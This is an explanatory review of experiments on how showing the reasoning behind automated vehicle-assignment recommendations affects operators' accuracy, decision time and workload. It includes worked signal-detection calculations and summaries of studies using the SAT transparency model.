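# Explaining automated recommendations to operators who supervise vehicles and robots: effects on accuracy, time and workload

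## What operators are told, and why it might help them

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automated vehicles or machines, monitors them and intervenes when necessary, rather than steering them directly. The arrangement predates modern drones. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) listed computer-aided manufacturing and medical patient monitoring among its uses, and described it as entering military command as computer aids were introduced there.

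A recommender is an automated aid meant to lighten the operator's load. It proposes an action, such as which vehicle to send, and leaves the final choice to the operator. One of its attractions in military aviation is that it could reduce staffing. Armed forces want fewer operators, or a single operator in charge of several uncrewed vehicles, according to Bhaskara's (2017) review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. Those vehicles differ in what they can do, and the mission may change while they are out, so the operator has to keep watching, replanning and reassigning. In *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management*, an account of US Army research on such teams, Barnes, Chen and colleagues (2016) judge that this complexity makes efficient work by one person "difficult at best".

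*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated task from the University of Western Australia. The operator sees a map with a search area and two uncrewed vehicles, which may be aircraft, ground vehicles or surface vessels. Each vehicle has figures for how long it will take to arrive, how easily third parties could discover it, and how much fuel it will use. Lower is better on all three. The mission gives each figure a weight, for instance 20% for arrival time and 40% each for discoverability and fuel. The map also shows hazards such as thunderstorms, which raise or lower one of a vehicle's figures only if they lie on its path. An automated aid called the Recommender lists the vehicle it calculates to be best as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The operator has 60 seconds to accept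 Plan A or choose Plan B.

### An aid that is usually right

The Recommender can leave a relevant hazard out of its calculation, or include the hazard but get the size of its effect wrong. In an example from Gegoff and colleagues, a hazard adds 14 minutes to an aircraft's journey, but the Recommender adds only 10. An error like this sometimes, but not always, makes it rank the wrong vehicle first.

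An operator can then err by accepting incorrect advice (misuse) or rejecting correct advice (disuse). The terms come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who used "misuse" more broadly, for any overreliance on automation, including the failure to monitor it. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, adds another possibility, in which the operator rightly overrides bad advice but then chooses something else that is also wrong. This cannot happen when there are only two vehicles to choose from.

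If an aid were always right, the operator could simply accept its advice. The difficulty comes when it is only usually right. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) set their version of the Recommender to give correct advice on 80% of missions, and told participants that it was highly reliable but not perfect. Suppose an operator knows only that. Accepting every recommendation over 100 missions would produce 80 right choices and 20 cases of misuse, where the operator accepts bad advice. If the operator instead rejected 30 recommendations without knowing which were wrong, on average 24 of those would have been correct. The operator would catch 6 errors, miss 14, and end with 62 right choices. To get more than 80 right, the operator has to know which recommendations to doubt.

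Gegoff and colleagues draw on models of supervisory monitoring, which assume that people attend to information according to its expected value and the effort needed to get it. If an aid has nearly always been right, checking it rarely turns up an error, so it is sensible for operators to check less, but the rare error then goes unexamined. Operators check an aid with a poor record more often, and those who carry this too far start to reject good advice as well as bad.

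### The hypothesis, and the worry

The basic hypothesis is that operators who can see the reasoning behind a recommendation can predict when it will be wrong. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) write in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that well-judged trust depends on skill in predicting the aid's errors, which in turn depends on understanding how the aid performs under different conditions.

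In the vehicle task, an operator who sees only "Plan A" and the raw map has to redo the whole calculation to find a fault. The fullest version of the display adds a bar graph that shows each vehicle's original figure, a symbol for every hazard included in the calculation, and the amount the aid added or subtracted. If the map shows a delay of 14 minutes and the graph shows 10, the operator can see the error directly. If the calculation left out a hazard, its symbol is missing from the graph. The operator might then reject the advice for this mission, knowing what is wrong with it, and still trust the aid on the next.

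Operators need something to check an explanation against. Without it, the explanation gives them more to read but little help in catching errors. Chen and colleagues say that a transparent system must also show accurate system status, so that operators can compare the factors behind a plan with the known state of things. In the simulated task, operators can use the map for this. In other settings, they may use outside knowledge. Bhaskara gives an example from an earlier model of transparency by Lyons, in which a robot locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. A supervisor who knows this and learns that the ground sensors are no longer dependable has reason to take over.

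Increasing operators' trust in the aid is also not part of the hypothesis, as Chen and colleagues state explicitly. An operator who learns from the display that an aid is unreliable ought to trust it less, so a rise in trust is by itself poor evidence that an explanation is effective.

However, an explanation may also persuade operators who have not checked it. The explanation and the advice come from the same calculation, so they will tend to agree even when that calculation is wrong. In the task that Tatasciore and colleagues used in 2025, the fuller display labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each capability and marks the better bar with a green border. If the aid has miscalculated, the labels and border may favour the wrong vehicle. An operator can find the mistake by reading the numbers, but one who only glances at the green borders may accept the bad advice. Psychologists call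 this automation bias, which means using the aid's output instead of actively seeking and weighing information. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier work in which fuller explanations shifted participants towards agreeing with the aid, and one experiment in which participants became worse at telling good advice from bad.

Some researchers go further and blame the recommendation itself, whether or not it is explained, because it takes part of the decision away from the operator. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this idea by comparing the same supporting information with and without a recommendation.

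More information takes longer to read, and Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as a display grew fuller, though they thought that projections calculated by the system could offset part of the increase. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, also set out the opposite argument, that judging an aid may take less effort when the relevant information is on the screen than when the operator has to work it out. Both arguments are reasonable, and which one holds presumably depends on how much arithmetic the display saves. The bar graph might well help an operator who has 60 seconds to compare three adjusted scores, while a paragraph of text might not help one who has only ten seconds.

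### Three levels of content

Researchers call the amount of such information "transparency", an imperfect term because it has two nearly opposite meanings. In research on automated advice, it means that the operator can see the machine's workings. But as van de Merwe and colleagues point out, engineers who build remotely operated robots use it for equipment so unobtrusive that the operator seems to handle the distant object directly.

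Definitions of transparency differ in whether they describe the interface or the operator's awareness. Chen and colleagues define it as the interface's capacity to help an operator comprehend the system's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Bhaskara defines it as the operator's awareness of how the system behaves, how reliable it is and what it intends. By Bhaskara's definition, an explanation that nobody reads provides no transparency. Experimenters can only vary what is on the screen, and one of the things they are trying to find out is whether operators become more aware as a result.

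The most common scheme for sorting what operators are told is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in their 2014 report. Its structure comes from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person first perceives the elements of a situation, then comprehends what they mean together, and then projects what will happen next. The SAT model divides what an operator needs to learn about the automated system into three levels.

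Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and intentions, and the action it proposes. In the report's example, a prototype control interface draws a vehicle's proposed route on the map as a dashed line, which turns solid once the operator confirms the plan.

Level 2 covers the reasoning behind a proposed action and the constraints that shaped the choice. In one design, the size of a vehicle's icon shows how soon it could reach the target, and the icon's opacity shows how well it suits the task. An operator who wonders why the aid passed over the closest vehicle can see at a glance that the vehicle lacks the necessary capability.

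Level 3 covers what the system expects to happen, including the chance of success and the uncertainty in the forecast. The report suggests a timeline with a row for each vehicle, where the length of a bar shows how long that vehicle will need to complete its part of the plan. The operator can use this to judge whether the plan fits the mission.

Chen and colleagues describe the SAT levels as different aspects of transparency, not all of which an operator will always need, although the numbering suggests a progression up to Level 3. In Endsley's theory, by contrast, awareness does build up from one level to the next. An operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome, which is Level 1 plus Level 3 without the reasoning. The model classifies information but does not by itself predict that an operator with three levels will perform better than one with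 two, and Chen and colleagues ended their 2014 report by asking other researchers to run the comparisons. Three years later, Bhaskara reviewed the five experiments then available and found that the fullest display had not always produced the best results, and that in some cases the extra information had made performance worse.

The boundaries between levels are not sharp, even in the original report. It lists a system's past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. It also places under Level 2 a display of how much fuel a proposed plan would consume, which looks much like a projected outcome.

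Researchers have since defined the levels of transparency differently. The displays that Bhaskara groups together as "high transparency" have little in common. One experiment added a statement of uncertainty, for example about how fog would affect speed. Another added a forecast of which vehicle would arrive first, and a third, in which participants guided a convoy, added the age of the report on which the advice was based. Definitions differ even within the Western Australian group. In 2024 Tatasciore and colleagues counted information about how the aid made its calculations as Level 2 and the projected impact of hazards as Level 3. In 2025 Gegoff and colleagues assigned the final scores to Level 2 and the calculations behind them to Level 3. A finding that "high transparency" helped, or did not, therefore means little unless the reader knows what the display showed.

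### What counts as an explanation

In this setting, an explanation is information shown with a recommendation to tell the operator why the system made it. This can include what went into the calculation, how the calculation ran, and what the system predicts will happen. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) similarly calls for drones that make their own decisions to provide the information they had at the time, the decision itself, and a rationale that a person can understand. Three other kinds of information often appear on the same screen and are easily confused with explanations.

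A state display shows a vehicle's position, speed or remaining fuel. These facts hold whether or not the aid has recommended anything, and they give no reason for preferring one vehicle to another. The SAT model counts vehicle status as part of transparency, at Level 1, whereas Gegoff and colleagues count additional information as transparency only when it accompanies a recommendation. State displays are still important because operators can use them to check an explanation against the facts.

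A statement of average reliability, such as "correct on 80% of missions", describes the aid's record over many cases. From it, an operator can learn how often to expect an error but not when, like the operator in the arithmetic above.

A statement of confidence changes from one recommendation to the next. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the aid marked each recommendation as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These labels may help an operator decide when to look harder, but not what to look for. The same paper distinguishes confidence, which is the likelihood that the final advice is correct, from a remark such as "it is uncertain how fog will affect speed", which concerns one input to the calculation.

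An aid that recommends sending an aircraft can give the operator four kinds of information. It can show a fact about the aircraft's state, such as that it has half a tank of fuel. It can give its average reliability, such as being right four times in five, or its confidence in this case, such as "somewhat confident". It can also give an explanation, such as that it allowed ten minutes for the hazard on the aircraft's route. Of the four, the operator can check only the explanation against the map, and might find that the allowance is four minutes too short.

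## How a typical experiment works and how decisions are scored

Much of the recent evidence comes from the University of Western Australia's vehicle task. Researchers there used it again in *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) to compare no, medium and high transparency.

A session lasts two to two and a half hours. The participants, mostly students, first learn to compare the vehicles without the aid and practise this on 20 missions. They then watch a presentation about the Recommender and complete 120 to 200 missions, with a cash bonus for good performance. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) allowed 60 seconds for each decision. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) allowed 25 seconds and counted a mission that ran out of time as an error. In some experiments each participant uses both displays in separate blocks, and half start with the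 fuller one so that neither display benefits more from practice. In others each participant sees only one display.

After every mission, participants learn whether the Recommender was right and whether they were. This feedback presumably helps them learn how much to rely on the Recommender, but operators in the field probably seldom get it so promptly.

### One mission, worked through

The operator finds the better vehicle by adjusting the figures on the map for any hazards and then comparing the vehicles on time to destination, discoverability and fuel. A vehicle gets the full weight of each capability on which its figure is lower, however small the difference. The vehicle with more than half the total weight is the right choice.

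Each mission shows four hazards, which the papers call environmental factors. A letter beside each symbol shows which capability the hazard affects (T, D or F), and a signed number gives the size of the effect. A separate window lists the same hazards in words. At least one of the four lies off both vehicles' paths, and the operator should ignore it.

A mission's weights affect how hard it is. With weights of 80/10/10, only the first capability matters. In 2025 Gegoff and colleagues gave 60% of missions harder weights, such as 40/30/30, where the operator has to compare the vehicles on at least two capabilities. Even with weights like 40/30/30 or 45/45/10, any two capabilities together outweigh the third, so the operator can ignore the percentages and pick the vehicle that is better on two of the three.

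Here is an invented mission with weights of 45/45/10. A storm on Vehicle 1's path adds 10 to its time.

| Capability (weight) | Vehicle 1 on the map | Vehicle 1 after the storm | Vehicle 2 | Better vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination (45%) | 30 | 40 | 34 | Vehicle 2 |
| Discoverability (45%) | 40 | 40 | 36 | Vehicle 2 |
| Fuel (10%) | 50 | 50 | 55 | Vehicle 1 |

With the storm, Vehicle 2 is better on time and discoverability, which together carry 90% of the weight, so it is the right choice. If the Recommender leaves the storm out of its calculation, it calculates that Vehicle 1 is better on time and fuel, which together carry 55%, and proposes it as Plan A. The operator should choose Plan B.

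### What each display reveals

Low transparency adds very little to the recommendation. In the 2024 experiment, and in the two that Tatasciore and colleagues published in 2025, it is a table in which capabilities with more weight have taller rows. The row heights show how the Recommender ranks the capabilities, but they give the operator no new facts, because the experimenters fix the weights in advance and the screen shows them as percentages. In the invented mission, the operator reads that Plan A is Vehicle 1 and has to do the whole comparison to discover that this is wrong.

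Medium transparency, as Gegoff and colleagues defined it in 2023, labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each capability and adds a bar graph of the Recommender's final scores. The bars for time would show 30 for Vehicle 1 and 34 for Vehicle 2. Nothing in the graph indicates that the 30 should be 40, so to find the error the operator has to notice the storm on the map, see that it affects time, and recompute the score.

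High transparency also shows the hazard symbols and the size of each adjustment. In the invented mission, the map shows a storm on Vehicle 1's path but the graph shows none above Vehicle 1's time bar, so the operator can spot the mismatch before doing any arithmetic.

The operator still has to add the 10 and compare 40 with 34 to work out whether the mismatch matters. Meanwhile, the green borders and "better" labels mark Vehicle 1 as better on both time and fuel.

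The low- and high-transparency displays differ in their labels, graph, borders and calculation details, so if operators do better with high transparency, the researchers cannot tell which of these helped. Comparing medium with high comes closer to isolating the effect of the calculation details, although in 2023 only the high version had green borders.

### Errors that do no harm

In some missions, the Recommender makes an error but still proposes the right vehicle. The researchers include these missions to discourage operators from scanning the graph for a missing symbol or a wrong number and choosing Plan B whenever they find one. If every faulty calculation led to bad advice, that shortcut would work and operators would not need to follow the reasoning.

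Suppose in the invented mission the Recommender adds 6 points for the storm instead of 10. Vehicle 1's time comes out at 36, which is wrong but still slower than Vehicle 2's 34. The Recommender correctly proposes Vehicle 2 as Plan A, so an operator who rejects the plan because of the wrong figure ends up with the worse vehicle.

The more of these missions there are, the better they discourage the shortcut. In the 2024 experiment, harmless errors occurred on 10% of the missions with correct advice, or seven or eight in a block of 100. Another 25 missions in the block had errors that made the advice wrong. An operator who rejected every plan with a visible error would have been right on more than 92% of missions, so the shortcut still worked very well for anyone who could spot the errors. In the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, harmless errors were about as common as harmful ones,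 so an operator who found an error still had to work out how it affected the ranking.

In both of their experiments, Gegoff and colleagues also asked participants whether the information on the display was accurate. In the 2023 experiment, accepting correct advice counted as a hit only if the participant also answered this question correctly, so someone who chose the right vehicle but overlooked a harmless error did not get a hit. Harmless errors also counted against the Recommender's stated reliability of 65% or 90%, so its advice was right somewhat more often than that. The 2023 hit rates are not directly comparable with those from 2024, when only the choice of vehicle counted. Being asked about accuracy may also have made participants check more carefully.

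### Time and workload

The researchers average decision times over correct decisions only, so the average does not change when an operator quickly accepts bad advice or checks for a long time and still chooses wrongly.

Perceived workload is the operator's own rating of mental effort, and the experiments use two scales to measure it. One is the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT), in which participants give a single number from 1 (very low) to 10 (very high) within five seconds of each mission. The other is the NASA Task Load Index, which participants usually complete at the end of a block or of the whole experiment. They rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. For each of the 15 possible pairs of items, they then choose the one that contributed more to their workload. An item's weight is the number of times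 they chose it, and the final score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

For example, an operator might rate mental demand 80 (and choose it 5 times), effort 60 (4 times), time pressure 70 (3 times), performance 40 (2 times), frustration 30 (once) and physical demand 5 (never). Multiplying each rating by its count and adding the results gives 960, which is divided by the 15 choices to give a workload score of 64.

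Operators rate their workload on the NASA scale from memory of dozens of missions, and one rating cannot show how workload differed between two displays that appeared in the same block. Tatasciore and colleagues had this problem in the first of their 2025 experiments, which mixed low- and high-transparency missions. In the second, they gave each display its own block and switched to ATWIT.

### Hit rate and correct rejection rate

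The hit rate (H) is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate (CR) is the share of incorrect recommendations that the operator rejects. Both are needed to judge an operator's decisions, because an operator who accepts every recommendation has a perfect hit rate but a correct rejection rate of zero.

In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the Recommender was right on 75% of missions. The average hit rate was .86 with low transparency and .91 with high transparency. The average correct rejection rate was .72 with low transparency and .73 with high transparency. One summary table in the paper swaps the two hit rates, but the text and the more detailed figures support the order given here.

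### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory turns these two rates into a measure of how well operators tell good advice from bad and a measure of how inclined they are to agree. It assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Correct recommendations seem sounder on average, but some incorrect ones seem sounder than some correct ones. The operator accepts any recommendation that seems sounder than some threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions of correct and incorrect advice, in standard deviations. Response bias (c) is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages, so a negative value means the operator leans towards agreeing.

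The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

F is the share of incorrect recommendations that the operator accepts, which equals 1 − CR. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for a proportion of .50, about 1 for .84, and negative for proportions below .50.

With low transparency, H is .86 and F is .28. Their z values are about 1.08 and −0.58, so d′ is about 1.66 and c is about −0.25. With high transparency, H is .91 and F is .27. Their z values are about 1.34 and −0.61, so d′ is about 1.95 and c is about −0.36. Participants were better at telling good advice from bad with high transparency, and also more inclined to agree.

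The published averages for d′ are higher, at 1.81 and 2.15, because Tatasciore and colleagues calculated a d′ for each participant and then averaged the results, instead of calculating one d′ from the average rates. The two methods give different results because z rises more and more steeply as a proportion approaches 1. For example, two operators with hit rates of .80 and .98 have z values of 0.84 and 2.05, which average 1.45, but their average hit rate of .89 has a z of only 1.23. Very accurate participants therefore raise the average d′ above the d′ calculated from the average rates.

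A perfect hit rate also prevents d′ from being calculated directly, because z(1) is infinite. The researchers therefore replace a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of missions of that type. When correct recommendations outnumber incorrect ones, this correction can produce a positive d′ for an operator who has shown no ability to tell them apart. For example, in a block with 75 correct and 25 incorrect recommendations, an operator who accepted all 100 without looking would get a d′ of about 0.42.

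### Overall accuracy

The share of missions on which the operator chooses the right vehicle also depends on the Recommender's reliability (r):

overall accuracy = r·H + (1 − r)·CR

At a reliability of .75, overall accuracy is .75 × .86 + .25 × .72 = .825 with low transparency and .865 with high transparency. Always accepting the advice would give an accuracy of .75, so with either display participants were, on average, more accurate than the Recommender.

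However, they had also done better than the Recommender without its help, choosing the right vehicle on 82% to 84% of practice missions, about as often as they later did with low transparency. The comparison is rough because they had only 20 practice missions and were still learning. Gegoff and colleagues considered 20 too few to compare aided with unaided performance in their 2023 experiment.

High transparency adds four right choices per 100 missions, nearly all of them hits. The higher hit rate adds 3.75 right choices over the 75 correct recommendations, and the higher correct rejection rate adds 0.25 over the 25 incorrect ones. Even if the correct rejection rate had stayed at .72, d′ would have risen from 1.66 to about 1.92 and overall accuracy from .825 to .8625. Sensitivity and accuracy can therefore both improve even when participants reject incorrect recommendations no more often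 than before.

The last row of this table is an invented case in which high transparency helps operators catch more errors but does not change their hit rate.

| Case | H | CR | d′ | c | Overall accuracy | Bad advice accepted per 100 missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency, 2024 | .86 | .72 | 1.66 | −0.25 | .825 | 7.0 |
| High transparency, 2024 | .91 | .73 | 1.95 | −0.36 | .865 | 6.75 |
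| Invented case | .86 | .81 | 1.96 | −0.10 | .848 | 4.75 |

The invented operators in the last row have almost the same d′ as the real operators with high transparency. Their overall accuracy is lower, but they accept bad advice much less often. Overall accuracy gives needless rejections and missed errors equal weight. If missed errors are more dangerous, a supervisor might well prefer the invented operators.

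For the same reason, a lean towards agreeing is not necessarily a fault. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold under signal detection theory is c = ln[(1 − r)/r] / d′, where r is the reliability. With a reliability of .75 and a d′ of 1.66, c is about −0.66, a much stronger lean than participants showed with low transparency. Operators who adopted this threshold would raise their overall accuracy from 82.5% to about 84%, but would catch only 57% of the bad recommendations instead of 72%.

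Correct rejection rates are also less precise than hit rates, because a mostly reliable aid gives each participant few errors to catch. In the 2024 experiment, one decision changed a participant's hit rate by just over one percentage point and the correct rejection rate by four points. The 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues had ten incorrect recommendations for each display, so one decision changed the correct rejection rate by ten points. Such an experiment that shows no change in correct rejections may have missed an improvement that would have been easy to detect in hits.

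## Effects on accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice

Participants who see a fuller explanation usually accept more of the correct advice. In some experiments they also rejected more of the incorrect advice, but six experiments with the Western Australian vehicle task, taken together, show no reliable gain in rejecting it.

### Defending a base

The most encouraging results come from *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants commanded a mixed group of air, ground and sea vehicles that defended a military base. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative, and participants chose between them. They each completed three blocks of eight missions, one block for each level of transparency. Plan A was wrong on three of the eight missions, so the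 agent's recommendation was correct only 62.5% of the time.

The simplest display Bhaskara describes stated the plan and gave no reasons. The middle one added the agent's reasoning, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic that showed how factors such as speed, coverage and vehicle capabilities affected the choice. The fullest also showed participants the agent's uncertainties, such as the effect of fog on speed.

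The table shows the results. Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and their gain over the simplest one, so the simplest display's rates are calculated from those figures. The other columns are calculated from these average rates using the formulas in the previous section.

| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c | Overall accuracy | Bad advice accepted per 100 missions |
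|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | .76 | .55 | 0.83 | −0.29 | .68 | 17 |
| Plan and reasoning | .87 | .67 | 1.57 | −0.34 | .80 | 12 |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | .89 | .81 | 2.10 | −0.17 | .86 | 7 |

Participants rejected correct advice and accepted incorrect advice less often when the display showed more than the plan. Adding the reasoning accounted for nearly all of the rise in correct advice accepted, since adding uncertainty information raised the rate by only two more points, which was not statistically significant. Rejections of incorrect advice rose significantly with each addition. When the display showed the plan, reasoning and uncertainty information together, participants accepted incorrect advice less than half as often as with the plan alone, and neither their decision times nor their workload ratings increased.

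Participants also trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the simplest, although their trust in its analysis of information did not change. They still caught more of its errors, so they were not simply accepting more recommendations, right or wrong, which would have made the rise in trust worrying.

The errors in this task were probably easier to catch because they arose from outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, which participants received messages about before each mission. The explanation itself was always accurate, so a participant could compare what the agent had considered with the messages and notice that the plan did not fit. In the Western Australian task, by contrast, the mistake is in the explanation.

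The agent's low reliability may also have helped, because operators have good reason to check an aid that is wrong three times in eight. However, each block contained only three errors, so one decision changed a participant's correct rejection rate by 33 percentage points. The averages across participants are therefore informative, but an individual's score is not.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar base-defence task, also with three levels of transparency. In the version Stowers and colleagues presented in 2016, which Bhaskara reviewed, even the simplest display included reasoning. It showed how much weight the agent gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, with a short justification for each plan. The next display added a forecast of how well each plan would do, and the fullest added the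 agent's uncertainties and the assumptions it made to deal with them.

Stowers and colleagues found in 2016 that the hit rate was lowest with reasoning alone and highest with the fullest display, but they did not report whether the difference was statistically significant. Van de Merwe and colleagues later described the journal article as a replication of Mercado's result, with more correct responses as transparency increased. The two experiments therefore both indicate that participants can benefit from seeing more than reasoning alone. If the later experiment kept the 2016 displays, all of its participants saw reasoning, so it cannot show whether reasoning is better than no reasoning.

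### Choosing a convoy's route

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory found a different pattern when participants guided a convoy through a simulated city. An agent sometimes recommended a change of route. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. Meanwhile, all participants had to watch for threats and answer messages from their commanders. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) connected this research with complacency, in which operators stop checking an automated aid.

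According to Bhaskara, participants who saw the reason accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than either of the other groups. The groups did not differ in how often they rejected good ones. A combined score for correct acceptances and correct rejections was only marginally better with the reason than without it, presumably because it included acceptances of good recommendations, which had not changed.

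It is unclear why showing the report's age undid the gain. Bhaskara suggests that too much information can push an operator out of the loop and encourage complacency. Wright and colleagues noted that the extra detail seemed to create ambiguity. An hour-old report of fog might still be accurate, or the fog might have cleared, and the display did not help participants judge which was true. If the problem was the amount of information, designers should show less, but if it was ambiguity, they could keep the report's age and add guidance on how much it matters.

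### Conflicting accounts of one experiment

In 2021 Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues published an experiment with a vehicle task that also used an aid called the Recommender. The aid proposed two plans, which participants checked against each vehicle's arrival time, search time and fuel consumption. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that transparency makes decisions more accurate. Later papers cite it as a warning, because participants given more transparency agreed with the aid more, rejected less of its bad advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

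Both descriptions could be true if "accuracy" means the share of missions on which participants chose the right vehicle. Suppose an aid is right 75% of the time, and a fuller display raises the hit rate from .80 to .90 but lowers the correct rejection rate from .75 to .55. Overall accuracy rises from .79 to .81 because good recommendations are three times as common as bad ones, so a reviewer who looked at that measure would call the display a success. But d′ falls from about 1.52 to 1.41, and operators accept 11 bad recommendations per 100 missions instead of 6.

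These figures are invented, so they cannot show what happened in 2021. They also cannot support the broader statement by van de Merwe and colleagues that correct rejections as well as correct acceptances improved in three experiments with proposals, apparently including this one. Until that conflict is resolved, this experiment should not count as evidence that explanations help operators catch errors.

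Mercado's participants read verbal reasons and a graphic, and had to notice when a plan conflicted with something they had learned from a message. The Recommender's participants had to check vehicles against a fixed set of criteria. An explanation may well help operators more with Mercado's task, because they have information that the aid lacks. When operators have the same facts as the aid, finding an error means repeating some of its work.

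### Six experiments combined

In 2025 Tatasciore and colleagues combined the results of six of their group's experiments on low and high transparency in the vehicle task. Four were earlier studies. In the two new ones, participants could also choose the transparency level in some blocks, but the analysis compared only the low and high displays that the experimenters had assigned.

The new experiments were disappointing. In the first, with 73 students, high transparency raised the hit rate from .88 to .92, but it also strengthened the tendency to agree (c moved from −0.30 to −0.48). Correct rejections did not differ reliably and were, if anything, fewer with high transparency. Sensitivity did not change. The researchers chose a sample size that gave a 95% chance of detecting an effect on accuracy as large as in their earlier work, so bad luck is a possible but not very convincing explanation.

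Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that the explanation may have been less useful because participants had six seconds to study the mission before any advice appeared. They also thought that randomly alternating low- and high-transparency displays may have kept participants from settling on a way to use the high-transparency display. The second experiment, with 88 students, removed the preview and showed each display in a separate block. Participants again accepted more correct advice with high transparency but did not reject more incorrect advice.

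The second experiment provides modest or no support for an effect on sensitivity, depending on the analysis. The initial test for any difference among the three conditions was not significant (p = .07), so the researchers did not test low against high directly. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between low and high, which they calculated for the combined analysis, excluded zero. That comparison is the relevant one here, though it is reasonable to treat the interval with some caution because the researchers had not planned to rely on it.

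They combined the experiments with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from one experiment to the next. In its usual form, the model calculates:

combined effect = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/(vᵢ + τ²)

Here yᵢ is the difference between high and low transparency in experiment i, and vᵢ is the square of its standard error. A more precise experiment has a smaller vᵢ and so gets more weight. The term τ² is the estimated variance of the true effect between experiments. If τ² is zero, every experiment is assumed to measure the same effect, and the weights depend only on precision.

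For example, suppose d′ rises by 0.40 in one experiment, with a standard error of 0.10, and by 0.10 in another, with a standard error of 0.15. If τ² is zero, the combined rise is 0.31, with a standard error of 0.08. If τ² is 0.02, the less precise experiment gets relatively more weight, so the combined rise falls to 0.28 and its standard error grows to 0.13. The larger standard error suits the vehicle experiments, which differed in time pressure and other details. But with only six experiments, any estimate of τ² is rough.

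Across the six studies, high transparency raised the hit rate and sensitivity. It did not reliably raise the correct rejection rate, and it made participants more inclined to agree with the advice. Participants also decided faster and rated their workload lower. Tatasciore and colleagues conclude that sensitivity rose because participants accepted more good advice rather than because they rejected more bad advice.

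Signal detection theory allows two interpretations of this result. The explanation may have made good advice seem sounder without making bad advice seem less sound. Or it may have made bad advice easier to recognise, but participants became more willing to accept advice at the same time, which cancelled the benefit. The analysis cannot distinguish between these interpretations because both produce the same hit and correct rejection rates.

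On the first reading, designers would need to change the display so that errors stand out. On the second, the same display could help operators catch more errors if training or incentives persuaded them to keep their old standards for accepting advice. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, for instance, participants with high transparency could in theory have rejected 81% of the bad advice instead of 73%, if they had accepted no more of the good advice than with low transparency.

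Tatasciore and colleagues rightly included both of their new experiments in the combined analysis, although one failed to reproduce the earlier benefit to sensitivity. They argue that such analyses should contain every result because omitting failures exaggerates an effect. The combined result is therefore good evidence about this task. But all six experiments came from one laboratory and used closely related displays and mostly student participants. If some quirk of the bar graph encourages agreement, it would affect the results of all six.

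The analysis may not cover every vehicle experiment that members of the group have been involved in. All four of the earlier studies in it showed higher sensitivity with high transparency, so the 2021 experiment with the Recommender cannot be one of them if it really found lower sensitivity. Its task and displays may have been too different to include.

### Reviews of other tasks

van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for experiments on transparency published between January 2000 and January 2021. They found 1,714 records, removed 139 duplicates, read 59 articles in full and kept 17. About half of the studies concerned military tasks, and the others included civil aviation, a nuclear control room and self-driving cars.

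Only six of the seventeen studies asked participants to respond to proposals, which limits the evidence on accepting and rejecting advice. In six others, participants only monitored the automation, and in the remaining five they supervised it and stepped in when necessary. Among the six studies that used proposals, van de Merwe and colleagues report improvements in both correct acceptances and correct rejections in three, and no effect in one. An experiment on air traffic control reported a related benefit, with fewer conflicts between aircraft.

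The review also notes that none of its studies reported worse decision accuracy. This is reassuring about overall accuracy but provides little evidence about how operators handle bad advice, since accuracy can rise even as they accept more of it. The review also predates the experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues published between 2023 and 2025, which provide much of the evidence that correct rejections do not improve.

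van de Merwe and colleagues did not calculate an average effect, because some of the studies reported too few statistics. They instead recorded whether each measure improved, worsened or stayed the same. That method gives a study with ten participants the same vote as one with 176, which were the smallest and largest samples in the review. It also treats a failure to detect a difference as if there were none.

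Sargent, Walters and Wickens tried to quantify the benefits of transparency in a 2023 meta-analysis. Tatasciore and colleagues cite it and the review by van de Merwe and colleagues to support the view that transparency makes people use automation more accurately, usually without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

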